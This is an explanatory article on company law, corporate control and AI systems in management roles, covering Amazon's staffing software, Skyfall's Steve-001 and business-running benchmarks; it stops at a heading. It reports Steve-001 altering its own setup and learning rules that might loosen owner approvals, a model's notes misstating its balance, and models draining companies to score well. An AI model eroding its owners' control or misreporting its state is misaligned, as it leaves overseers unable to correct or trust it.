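# AI systems that run companies, and companies that control other artificial persons

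## What an artificial person is and what it means to control one

The law treats a company as a person, although it is not a human being. A company can own a building, sign a lease and go to court, but it has no mind, so somebody has to decide what it does. For most of the history of companies, humans made these decisions, either directly or through another company. AI systems have now begun to make some of them, and lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina have drafted bills for companies that AI would run. The ideas needed to understand these changes come from company law, and most of them predate computers.

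### Natural and artificial persons

Lawyers call a human being a *natural person*. An *artificial person* (or "juridical person") is anything else that a legal system treats as able to hold rights and duties. Corporations are the most common kind, but *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) also lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. Legal personhood is therefore a status that a state grants, usually because doing so is useful, and it does not require a mind. In 1819, the US Supreme Court described the corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

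Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest US companies, a corporation can sue and be sued in its own name. It can buy, hold and sell property, borrow money, make contracts and appoint people to act for it. It can outlive its founders. It can also own shares in other companies and vote them as any other owner would, which makes chains of companies possible.

### Who does what in a small company

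Larch Coffee, Inc., an invented Delaware corporation, sells coffee from two kiosks. Its *owners*, or shareholders, are Ana, who put in $60,000 for 60 shares, and Ben, who put in $40,000 for 40.

Day-to-day authority over a company belongs to its board of directors, not its shareholders, according to Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks. Owning 40 shares therefore does not give Ben the right to change the prices at a kiosk. Larch's three *directors* are Ana, Ben and Chloe, an accountant who owns no shares and does not need to. They decide by majority vote, and they owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. In Delaware every director must be a natural person.

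The board appoints *officers* to run the company's day-to-day business, and the bylaws or a board resolution set their titles and duties. Larch's main officer is its chief executive, Dev, who hires the baristas and signs the leases.

If Ana and Ben had instead chosen a limited liability company (LLC), a US form governed mainly by an agreement among its owners, they would be its *members*. They could run it themselves or appoint a *manager* to do so. "Manager" here means a legal office, while most talk of "AI managers" uses the word in its ordinary sense, for anyone who directs other people's work.

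### Limited liability and its exception

For a long time a company had no existence apart from its owners, so anyone who won a lawsuit against it could take an owner's house. Scherer (2016) explains in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* that investors therefore put money only into companies they could watch closely, which left companies with few owners and little ability to pay for anything large. The modern corporation solved this problem by combining separate personhood with *limited liability*, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in.

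Suppose a boiler in one of the kiosks scalds a customer and a court awards her $500,000. Larch has $120,000 in assets and no insurance, so she can collect at most $120,000, and the other $380,000 goes unpaid. Ana and Ben lose their stakes, but their savings are safe. The rule protects them only as owners, though. If Dev had ignored a warning about the boiler, he might be liable for his own carelessness.

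Courts sometimes set the rule aside and make the owners pay if someone has used the company to commit fraud or injustice. Lawyers call this *piercing the corporate veil*. If Ana had moved Larch's cash into her own account the day after the accident, a court might well order her to pay the customer. Merely owning a company that cannot pay its debts is not enough. The classic case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which English judges treated a company as a separate legal person from the man who held nearly all its shares. Susan Watson, in Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age*, questions whether shareholders' current protection should extend to every wrong a company commits, since they ultimately control the company and take the benefits.

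### Legal agents and AI agents

A company can act only through somebody else, so the law needs rules for when one person's act counts as another's. These rules make up the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the *principal*, and another, the *agent*, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty. When Dev signs a lease for Larch, he is a legal agent and Larch is the principal, so the landlord's contract is with Larch, not Dev.

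An agent's authority extends beyond the literal instruction. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss telling an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services that charge $100 and $75. Whether the assistant had authority to make that choice depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe the boss wanted.

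A principal can also be bound if something it did led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. That doctrine has limits. In a 2006 case, a seller of scrap railcars took an order from a man who wrote from another company's e-mail domain, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court held that the company had not authorised him to buy railcars by lending him an e-mail address.

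"AI agent" is a computer science term that implies none of this. It means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) compares language models to "copilots", which produce content when asked, and AI agents to "autopilots", which take actions themselves.

An AI agent, however skilled, cannot be a legal agent because it is not a legal person. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), explains that both parties to an agency relationship must be persons, able to hold rights and owe obligations. The law requires little else of an agent. A corporation can be one, and so can a minor, who can even bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor. A computer program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so DeMott treats it, like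 a typewriter or a fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it.

An employer can sometimes escape liability for an injury an employee causes, if the employee had left the job to pursue business of his own. In DeMott's account, the user of a malfunctioning program has no such argument, even if nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline said it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

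DeMott was writing about programs that followed fixed instructions, but newer systems have not yet unsettled her view. Chesterman, writing in 2026, still classes AI systems as "tools and property". He thinks most states could make them persons, but that none has to and none should yet. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes the bans but describes current US law in the same way.

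Four states have ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and, in April 2026, Tennessee. Tennessee's bill was partly a response to companies naming AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But AI Frontiers points out that none of the four laws addresses whether a non-person may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person.

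An AI system cannot own anything because it is not a legal person. The money in a bank account belongs to the person or company whose account it is, even if an AI system has the password and decides where every dollar goes.

### The four parts of control

*Control* of a company is the power to decide what it does, whether by legal right or in practice. Delaware's test for a "controlling stockholder", which it uses to police deals between a company and its dominant owner, covers both kinds. A stockholder qualifies by holding a majority of the votes or a right to choose most of the directors. A stockholder with only a third of the votes also qualifies if that stake, together with managerial authority over the business, gives them the same power as a majority would.

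In a one-woman company, one person has everything that goes with control, but in most other companies it is divided among different people. Suppose, for example, that Larch Coffee has since raised money by selling Esther non-voting shares that carry 70% of any dividend.

The *legal right to decide* belongs to the board. If Ana, Ben and Chloe vote to close a kiosk, it closes.

Dev has the *practical power to decide*. The board meets four times a year and has approved everything he has put to it. He knows the suppliers and the landlord, and the directors get most of their information from him.

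Ana has the *power to remove the decider*, at least at the top. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the votes can normally dismiss any director without giving a reason, and she has 60%. A board she chose could then dismiss Dev. This power influences an agent even when nobody uses it, because an agent who wants to keep the job tries to do what the principal wants. Kolt doubts that such incentives will work as well on AI agents. A principal could still remove an AI agent, but the threat of removal might not make it do what the principal wants.

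Esther has the largest *claim on the profits*. Of every $100 in dividends, she receives $70, Ana $18 and Ben $12. A claim on profits gives its holder no control by itself. It belongs on the list because it is usually why people want the other powers, and because someone who follows the money through Larch will arrive at Esther, the only investor without a vote.

Suppose Dev starts taking his prices and his orders from a program, and after a year he has not changed any of its figures. Practical power has moved to the program, though no one voted on it and no public record shows it. Practical power is the only one of the four that software can clearly hold today. Software cannot own shares, so it has no shareholder's vote and no claim on dividends. Lawyers disagree about whether a company's founding documents could give software a legal right to decide.

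### A scale of AI roles

We can judge how much of this power an AI system has more accurately from what a human must still do before its output changes anything, and what a human could do to stop it, than from its job title, which is a poor guide.

The lowest level is the *adviser*, which Kolt calls a copilot. The program at Larch suggests raising the price of a latte to $5.20, but the price stays the same until Dev changes the menu.

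An adviser becomes an *operator within limits* when it gets the means to act and no longer needs approval for each act. Larch might give the program a payment card and let it reorder beans from two approved suppliers, up to $500 an order. Larger orders still need Dev's approval, and Dev sets both the goal and the limits. An adviser can also become an operator without being given any new permission. If Dev approves 400 suggestions a day by clicking "accept all", the program is an operator, even if it is officially still an adviser.

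A *manager* decides what needs doing, who will do it, and how. It divides the budget, gives instructions to staff or to other AI agents, and sets their limits. Humans above it review results instead of individual acts, and can overrule or replace it. Kolt discusses a borderline instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has set a target and very little else. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must report back, and whether it may delegate parts of the job to other agents, human or AI. The more of these questions the system decides for itself, the closer it is to being a manager.

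The last step is the *controller with no human above it*. A manager becomes a controller when nobody is left who can overrule or remove it. Someone might arrange this on purpose, or it might happen through neglect, for instance if the only person with the right to replace the system dies and nobody takes over her shares. Some cases are hard to classify. If Larch would collapse within a week of switching the program off, Ana can still switch it off, but she will hesitate to, so the program's position is stronger than the word "manager" suggests.

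None of these steps measures competence. A company can give a manager's powers to a system that is bad at the job.

### A chain of control

Control can form a chain. Suppose Ana, the investor, buys out the others and reorganises. She now owns all the shares of Larch Holdings, a holding company, whose business is to own other companies. Larch Holdings owns all the shares of Larch Coffee, the operating company, which has the kiosks, the leases and the bank account. Larch Coffee's board lets an AI manager run the business day to day. The AI manager directs three worker agents. One buys the beans, another answers customers and the third draws up the baristas' shifts.

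The chain has three kinds of link. Ana directs Larch Holdings through her votes, and Larch Holdings directs Larch Coffee through its votes. Both links are legal rights that a court would enforce. The board gives the AI manager access to accounts and passwords, and the board can withdraw that access. The AI manager is linked to the worker agents only by instructions passing between programs. Neither of these lower links is an agency relationship in law. If the buying agent orders 1,000 kilos of beans instead of 100, the supplier's claim is against Larch Coffee, the only legal person at that end of the chain. If Larch Coffee cannot pay, the supplier would normally have to pierce two corporate veils to reach Ana.

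Suppose Ana wants the buying agent stopped and every director below her refuses. She can replace the board of Larch Holdings. The new board can vote the holding company's shares in Larch Coffee to replace that company's board, which can then order someone to cut off the AI manager's access. An engineer with the administrator's password could cut off that access in a minute without owning any shares.

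## AI systems with management roles in existing companies

Companies have announced AI directors and AI chief executives since at least 2014. Most of these systems had less power than the fictional AI manager at Larch Coffee, though some software with no job title has had more power. An AI system holds a *management role* if it decides what a business or its staff will do and those decisions take effect without a human approving each one. A system that only gives advice does not hold a management role, even if the company calls it the chief executive.

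### Four questions about a role

*Does the system's decision take effect without human approval?* It does if Larch's program moves a barista to the other kiosk and her phone shows the new shift at once, but not if Dev, the human chief executive, has to press a button first and really considers each move.

It matters who can override the AI system, how quickly they can do so, and whether they would find out about a bad decision in time. For example, the right to reverse a bad order of beans is of little use after the beans have arrived.

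*Who signs?* Somebody has to put a name to the lease, the bank forms and the tax return, and that person can refuse.

*Who owes the duties of the office?* A director who fails in loyalty or care can face a lawsuit.

The answers to the questions about approval and override show how much practical power a system has. Signatures and duties always belong to humans or companies, and it is useful to know which ones.

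### Titles without the powers

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL was supposed to keep the firm from investing in fashionable, overpriced inventions by measuring how much public attention a topic received. Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, calls the announcement a publicity stunt. VITAL was only an observer, so it could inform the directors but took no part in their decisions. Jung thinks a real appointment would have had no legal effect, even in countries that allow companies to sit on boards, because a program is neither a human nor a company.

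An observer could still have real power. If Larch's directors resolved never to open a kiosk at a site that the program scored below 60, scores below 60 would act as vetoes until the directors repealed the resolution, even though the program had no vote.

In August 2022, the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft made a "virtual executive" named Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Tang Yu and Mika, a similar figure at the drinks company Dictador, worked as decision support, and PYMNTS reports that human executives kept the major decisions. Tang Yu may have settled some minor matters alone, which would make it an operator within limits, but that is much less than running a subsidiary.

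Some of these titles also advertise a product. HeyBoss.AI sells teams of AI "executives" to other businesses. Its founder, Xiaoyin Qu, made an AI avatar the company's chief executive and had it help negotiate a $3.5 million funding round, according to Fortune's *Would you replace your CEO with an AI avatar* (2025). Despite its name, Meta's "CEO agent" is an adviser to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who is training it to help him with his work, according to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*, a Swedish report from July 2026.

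### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon's warehouse software has no such title, but it has come closer to managing people. In spring 2019, Amazon executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommended where workers should go and updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it, but the executives mostly told them not to, according to BloombergQuint's *Inside Amazon flagship fulfillment center where machines run the show*. At first the program overreacted to small shifts in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. The head of the shipping department believed his team would have done better than the software, and found it hard not to intervene. The software improved over time.

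In 2026 Amazon was testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a tool that rechecks warehouse staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed stations to busier ones. Internal documents seen by Business Insider contained projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

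The tool initially gave advice, which some managers ignored. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, describes managers who asked engineers to switch off automated features. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses kept more staff than the plan allowed, or edited time records to hide hours.

The managers complained that the software took people away after a brief dip in parcels, although the volume might recover within minutes, and that it treated workers as interchangeable. According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, one manager asked whether it understood that Henry, who weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing parcels than Henrietta, who is 67 and weighs less than 45 kilos.

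Amazon's planners concluded that it was not enough for the software to advise managers. According to one internal document, nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right, because if the software recommends moving six packers and the manager moves two, either could be at fault for a backlog an hour later. But permanent enforcement keeps managers from using what they know and subjects workers to the software's mistakes. Amazon could get much the same measurement by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing those shifts with the rest.

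A planning document nevertheless set enforcement as the goal for 2026. Soon after one pilot began, a warehouse manager asked for someone to turn the system off immediately and promised to explain later. newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the same reporting, adds that a product manager agreed within minutes to disable enforcement temporarily.

While enforcement was on, the software had a narrow power over workers, because it decided which station they should go to instead of only advising on it. The warehouse manager was nominally in charge of the building but had to ask a product team elsewhere in the company to stop the software, so part of the power to override it had moved from the warehouse floor to that team.

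Amazon disputes this account. It told Business Insider that the trial covered a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the complaints were neither widespread nor persistent. Those statements and the internal messages can both be true if enforcement ran only briefly at a few sites. The messages are good evidence of what the software could do during a pilot but weak evidence of how Amazon's warehouses usually operate.

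### Skyfall AI's three businesses

Skyfall AI, a start-up with offices in San Francisco and Toronto, wants to automate the whole job of running a company. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million, put its AI in charge and try to double the revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS, the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans would sign the acquisition documents, set up the banking and file the taxes.

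The AI would have few human subordinates. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall was looking for a business whose owner ran it alone or with one to five workers, and that any workers would receive a departure package. However, Dagens PS reported that Kaheer Suleman, Skyfall's technical chief, said humans should always remain responsible to some extent.

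By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and was running them with Steve-001, a network of AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

According to Skyfall AI, a "policy engine" compares each action Steve proposes with a list of rules, taking into account the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. The engine then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. If an owner allowed refunds of up to $30, for example, a $25 refund would go out at once and a $45 refund would wait for approval.

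Steve is therefore an operator when it handles the $25 refund and an adviser when it handles the $45 one. It also has some of a manager's powers, since it plans the work and divides it among specialist agents. When two agents kept passing the same website update back and forth, Steve changed its own setup so that a coordinating agent would resolve such disputes.

Skyfall calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO" and says it runs the businesses autonomously. By the four questions, Steve is a manager with an active human owner above it. The owner sets the goals and the permissions, and Skyfall says Steve's changes to itself must stay within them. But the policy engine also uses rules "learnt over time". The owner loses no control if these rules can only add restrictions, but could lose some without deciding to if they can allow actions that used to need approval. Skyfall's announcement does not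 specify which kind of rule Steve can learn.

The results so far are mixed. One business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third had been on Steve for only a week. Skyfall says the second business had been declining for five years and has now stabilised, which may be an achievement.

These figures come from Skyfall, and they are hard to interpret. Growth of 127.7% could mean a rise from $1,000 a month to $2,277. The growth covers a quarter, but Skyfall said only that Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of it may have come before Steve took over. Nobody ran a similar business without Steve for comparison. Skyfall plans to publish an anonymised dashboard for each business and to spend $2 million on five more start-ups, which should produce more cases.

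Skyfall may not be unusual among small firms. AI agents are increasingly taking on executive-level responsibilities at start-ups, which can then operate with far fewer employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Daily Report's *Small businesses turn to AI to fill executive-level roles*. "Executive-level" could mean either drafting a budget or spending it, and an agent that only drafts budgets does not hold a management role.

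### What directors may hand to an AI

Human directors already delegate most of a company's work, so having a program do some of it is not in itself a breach of duty. Jung, who writes mainly about German and Swiss law, says the board can delegate day-to-day business, and in practice has to, but must keep overall management, which means setting the company's strategy, deciding the main features of its organisation and monitoring the company.

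In a Swiss company, a program may take the minutes of a board meeting as long as the president signs them in person. Software may shortlist job applicants, but the board must appoint and monitor the senior executives. In a takeover, software may read the target company's documents, but humans must make the final decision to buy.

On this view, an AI is suited to handling refunds and advertising campaigns at Skyfall's businesses, but not to deciding to switch from selling software to selling furniture.

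The line between support and decision is less clear than these examples suggest. If a program reads 40,000 documents before a takeover and reports three problems, the directors will discuss those three. They make the final decision, but the program determines what they know about. Human subordinates have the same power over a board, as Dev does at Larch. Directors deal with it by asking questions and seeking second opinions, and they would need some equivalent for a program.

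### Care, oversight and reliance

Directors can be liable for how they use AI even when the delegation itself is lawful. According to Jung, they may be at fault for adopting a system too early, choosing one that does not suit the task, installing or instructing it badly, or failing to monitor it. In his example, a Swiss board introduces a self-executing personnel system that fails to pay an employee's private health insurance contributions, and the insurer refuses to reimburse the employee's treatment. The employee may be able to recover the loss from the responsible directors, but has to prove that they were at fault. The system's failure alone does not prove this, because the board might have tested the system carefully and checked its payments every month.

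Jung argues that directors will also have a duty to use AI if its reliable predictions make it part of the state of the art in management, but that they must not use a system that proves unreliable.

Delaware courts also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. A shareholder of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sued its directors after a listeria outbreak killed three people. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

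This duty is harder to perform if the AI manager also writes the board's reports. Suppose Larch's program orders the milk, reads the refrigerator sensors and drafts the monthly safety summary. If it misreads a sensor, it will keep selling the milk and report to the directors that the milk is fine. The directors need a source of information that does not pass through the program, such as a barista who can check the milk with a thermometer and phone Chloe.

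Because directors cannot check everything themselves, Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within their competence. But the statute describes such an expert as a "person", which a program is not. Directors are safer if a human officer examines the program's work and presents it to the board, because they are then relying on the officer.

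That only helps if the officer can evaluate the work. Suppose the program forecasts that a third kiosk will earn $90,000 a year. If an accountant had made the forecast, Chloe could ask how many customers she had assumed and why, and the accountant's reputation would depend on the answer. A language model will also produce an answer, but that answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the figure. The customer numbers may be made up too. People tend to trust automated outputs too much, and a fluent explanation can make that worse.

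A track record can partly replace an explanation. Steve attaches a forecast to its proposals and later compares the forecast with the result. After 500 advertising decisions, an owner would know how often Steve was right without understanding how it worked. Directors have the weakest grounds for relying on a program in the decisions that matter most to the company, such as a merger or a change of strategy. A company makes few such decisions and each one differs from the last, so a track record is much less useful. Jung observes that AI also tends to struggle with infrequent, complex judgements that do not follow rules.

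A company that gives work to a program may not be able to plead ignorance either. In another of Jung's examples, a director buys a car for the company, unaware that it is stolen, but the company's contract software has detected that the seller does not own it. On the traditional view, a company knows only what its current executives know, so it could claim to have bought the car in good faith. On a more recent view, it could not if the director had a duty to check the software, or if the company had programmed the software to pass the information on. Jung favours this result because a company should not benefit from leaving the checking to a machine.

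### The case for AI in the boardroom

AI systems are fast, do not get tired and can search far more data than a board could read. A program can go through the personal trades of every employee at a bank and pick out the suspicious ones. In a few minutes, it can test a company's budget against hundreds of possible changes in interest rates.

Supporters also argue that an AI system has no personal stake in its decisions, such as a salary to protect or friends to promote. Setting executive pay is the obvious application, since board members who set their own pay have a conflict of interest and shareholders are often badly placed to set it.

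Jung replies that the conflict remains, because the people who choose the system, set its goals and supply its data have interests of their own. Managers can influence which pay program the company buys and how the supplier configures it. Even if managers don't interfere, the program may learn from what comparable companies pay. If the boards of those companies have all overpaid their executives by 20%, a program that learns from their data will recommend overpaying by about 20%.

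The Amazon and Skyfall cases show that AI systems outside the boardroom also don't need a stake of their own to serve their owners' interests over those of a tired packer or a customer who wants a refund. Amazon wanted to save labour hours, and its software moved workers to do so. Skyfall wanted to double a company's revenue and gave that job to Steve.

Despite this objection, AI could still help with conflicts of interest. An independent committee could choose the program that sets managers' pay, publish its instructions and remove the managers' access to it. This would probably be better than letting managers negotiate with their friends. Jung accepts that directors would have to use AI if it turned out to remedy such conflicts, but they would also have to make sure that its programming and data were impartial. The *business judgement rule*, under which courts avoid second-guessing directors'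 honest and informed decisions, would not protect them, because it does not apply when directors have a conflict of interest.

Some supporters go further and imagine shareholders using AI to monitor managers directly, without a board. Jung replies that this is not only a technical matter, because directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets. If a system showed every shareholder what the managers were doing, a competitor could see it too by buying one share.

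## How well AI systems run a business on their own

The best AI systems can now run a simulated company for 500 days and end with more money than they started with, but a system that succeeds once may go bankrupt on its next attempt. In some simulations, simple fixed rules still beat most of these systems. Evidence from real businesses is weaker because AI systems run so few of them. Skyfall AI's figures for its three businesses cover only a few months of revenue. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has handed two shops to AI agents, and both were struggling to make a profit when journalists looked into their finances.

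### What running a business takes

Suppose Dev, Larch Coffee's chief executive, raises the price of a latte in September, and sales fall by 8% the next week. It also rained that week, so he has to work out how much of the fall came from the price. In November a rival opens across the road, and the September price may now be too high. Cutting the price will help only if he has also ordered more milk and put more baristas on the morning shift. Meanwhile he has bought a new espresso machine and won't know until summer whether it was worth the money.

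Dev's autumn requires the four skills that *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is designed to test: planning over a long period under uncertainty, getting information from noisy data, adapting to change, and coordinating many decisions towards one goal. Most tests of AI agents require much less. For example, an agent that fixes a software bug has a clear goal, works for a short time and soon finds out whether the fix worked.

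Success at short tasks is also weak evidence about long ones because errors accumulate. A conference slide from Andon Labs lists 2,000 turns, or rounds of action, for the company's vending-machine simulations and 175 or fewer for the other tests on the chart (AI Engineer, 2026). If an agent gets each turn right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 84% chance of completing 175 turns without a mistake, but only a 14% chance of completing 2,000. An agent will almost certainly make mistakes over a simulated year, so its results depend heavily on whether it notices and fixes them.

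### A software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, each model ran a fictional subscription-software company, NovaMind, which began with $1 million in cash and no customers. The goal was to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days, and the run ended early if cash fell below zero. The model could set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity and negotiate with large customers. At the start of each simulated week, the software around the model cleared the model's history, leaving only its instructions and whatever it had written in a memory file.

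The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality that depends on the price, and subscribes if the product meets both. The model has to infer these limits from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network. It pays for advertising and development immediately, but the revenue may arrive weeks later, and by then competitors may have raised customers' expectations.

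Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Claude Fable 5 had the best single result, $12.63 million, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. No other model ended any run with more than the $1 million it started with. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, went bankrupt in all three runs.

These are best-of-three results, but an owner only gets one run. Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, Sol's average is about $3.8 million, which might still attract an investor who could spread money over a hundred such companies. That average would not help Ana much if all her savings were in one of them. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost money slowly, and its best run ended with $365,346.

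A set of fixed rules with no language model ended with $15.76 million, more than any of the 16 models. The rules kept prices constant, concentrated advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and adjusted server capacity to recent use. However, the researchers had tried many versions of these rules in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas the models got no practice runs. The result shows that the models missed a simple, profitable strategy, but not that fixed rules would beat an AI system in a market nobody had explored. The rules and the models all earned far less than $2.2 billion, the researchers' loose estimate of the most a company could earn.

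The score counts only cash on the last day, so a model can do well while running its company down. Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8's lost all of its customers even earlier, yet they came second and third. Winding a company down can be sensible when the end date is known. Larch Coffee has no end date, so it would still need customers even if Dev left it with a full bank account. Fable 5 still had customers in the final week, which makes its result the most relevant to a real company.

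The two Claude models with the best results also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weak models. They put more of their advertising into the channel that worked best for each customer group, too. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. These are correlations in a few models, but they fit the idea that weak models fail because they don't understand their market.

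The software around a model also affects how well it runs a business. When the researchers replaced their own simple set-up with Claude Code and Codex, two popular tools for programming agents, Fable 5 and Sol took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. A business owner buys the whole system, so the model's name alone is a poor guide to how it will perform.

### Eight AI systems and a fixed policy in one market

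*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which rivals can change their strategies, unlike NovaMind's competitor, which follows a formula. Eight companies, each starting with $500,000 in cash, sell to the same customers for 500 days. Every seven days, the agents can revise their prices, stock orders, advertising and research. They see their own records and public information about the market, but not their rivals' accounts.

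The researchers first gave each of the eight companies to a different language model. They then replaced one model at a time with a fixed policy, "Rule CEO", and left the other seven in place. That made nine line-ups, and they ran each under three sets of random events, for 27 markets in total. Each model therefore has 24 results, as does Rule CEO.

| Rank | Who ran the company | Average score | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
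|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0 |
| 3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0 |
| 4 | Rule CEO (fixed policy) | −$47,300 | 0 |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 |
| 9 | Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 |

The score is a company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value. The fixed policy came fourth, ahead of five of the eight language models, although it lost money on average. Like the rules in CEO-Bench, it had the advantage of being tested beforehand, because the researchers had selected it in a search over 75 other simulated worlds. Two-thirds of all results were negative, which suggests that the market was hard for anyone. Qwen's small profit is uncertain, since its average turned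 negative in one of the repeated runs.

Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs of CEO-Bench but in none of 24 runs here. DeepSeek V4 Pro went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs but in only three of 24 here. Bankruptcy rates evidently depend heavily on the simulated market, so they are not a reliable estimate of the chance that a model would bankrupt a real company.

CEO Arena can also measure how one company's management affects its rivals. With Sol in charge instead of the fixed policy, a company scored $131,550 more on average, but its seven rivals together scored $221,220 less. With Astra in charge, the company scored $116,360 more and its rivals together scored $350,330 more. An owner who looked only at her own company's score would have slightly preferred Sol. Yan and colleagues suggest that Sol took more orders from its rivals, while the companies competing with Astra saved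 more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales. The averages come from only three sets of random events, so the exact amounts mean little.

### How an early mistake grows

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recorded the models' notes as well as their actions, so readers can follow a failure step by step. Each model ran a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it could not fire. It earned money by accepting contracts from six clients. About a third of the clients were traps. Once the model had accepted one of their contracts, the work at least tripled and the deadline became nearly impossible to meet. The model could see only its last 20 turns and a notepad that it kept.

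Of the 12 models, only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000, and each averaged over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average but not reliably. The study dates from April 2026 and newer models might do better, but how these models failed is still instructive.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two sensible rules in its notes on turn 7: accept a contract only if the staff can finish the work before the deadline, and do one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them.

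Employees in the simulation divide their time equally among their contracts, so a company that accepts several at once can miss every deadline. Suppose each of four $5,000 contracts would take the whole staff three working days and is due seven working days after the company accepts it. If the company finishes each contract before accepting the next, it delivers all four on time and earns $20,000. If it accepts all four on the same day and works on them together, it finishes them on day 12, after the deadline. It then earns nothing and pays a penalty of 35% of each price, or $7,000 in total.

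Failing early contracts also hurts the company on later ones. Each successful contract raises the company's reputation, which brings better-paid work. It also increases the client's trust, which can cut the work on that client's later contracts by up to half. A company that fails its first contracts has to keep taking poorly paid jobs that need the full amount of work, while still paying salaries every month.

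Sonnet then averaged about seven contracts at once, with a peak of 16. Seventeen contracts failed, and about seven of those would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Sonnet also stopped updating its notes, which still listed the company's balance as $152,000 when the company was bankrupt with an actual balance of minus $3,000.

Sonnet's mistake came partly from its instructions. Every model's prompt included an instruction to run several tasks at once when possible, along with a warning that employees would then work more slowly on each. Opus 4.6, which had the best average, made a rule of doing one contract at a time, but in practice averaged two. YC-Bench therefore partly tests whether a model will depart from bad advice. A willingness to do so is useful in a chief executive, but it might worry an owner who expects an AI manager to follow her instructions.

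Trap clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Half the models accepted trap contracts more often than random choice would have, probably because those contracts offered high pay, and in two-thirds of the runs the notes listed no clients to avoid. Useful notes didn't always prevent mistakes. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had one month of cash left, but with six days left it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had always failed. In one run, even Opus accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist. He and colleagues conclude that a model has to notice a problem, record it, find the record later and act on it, and that different models fail at different stages.

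### A football club for 20 years

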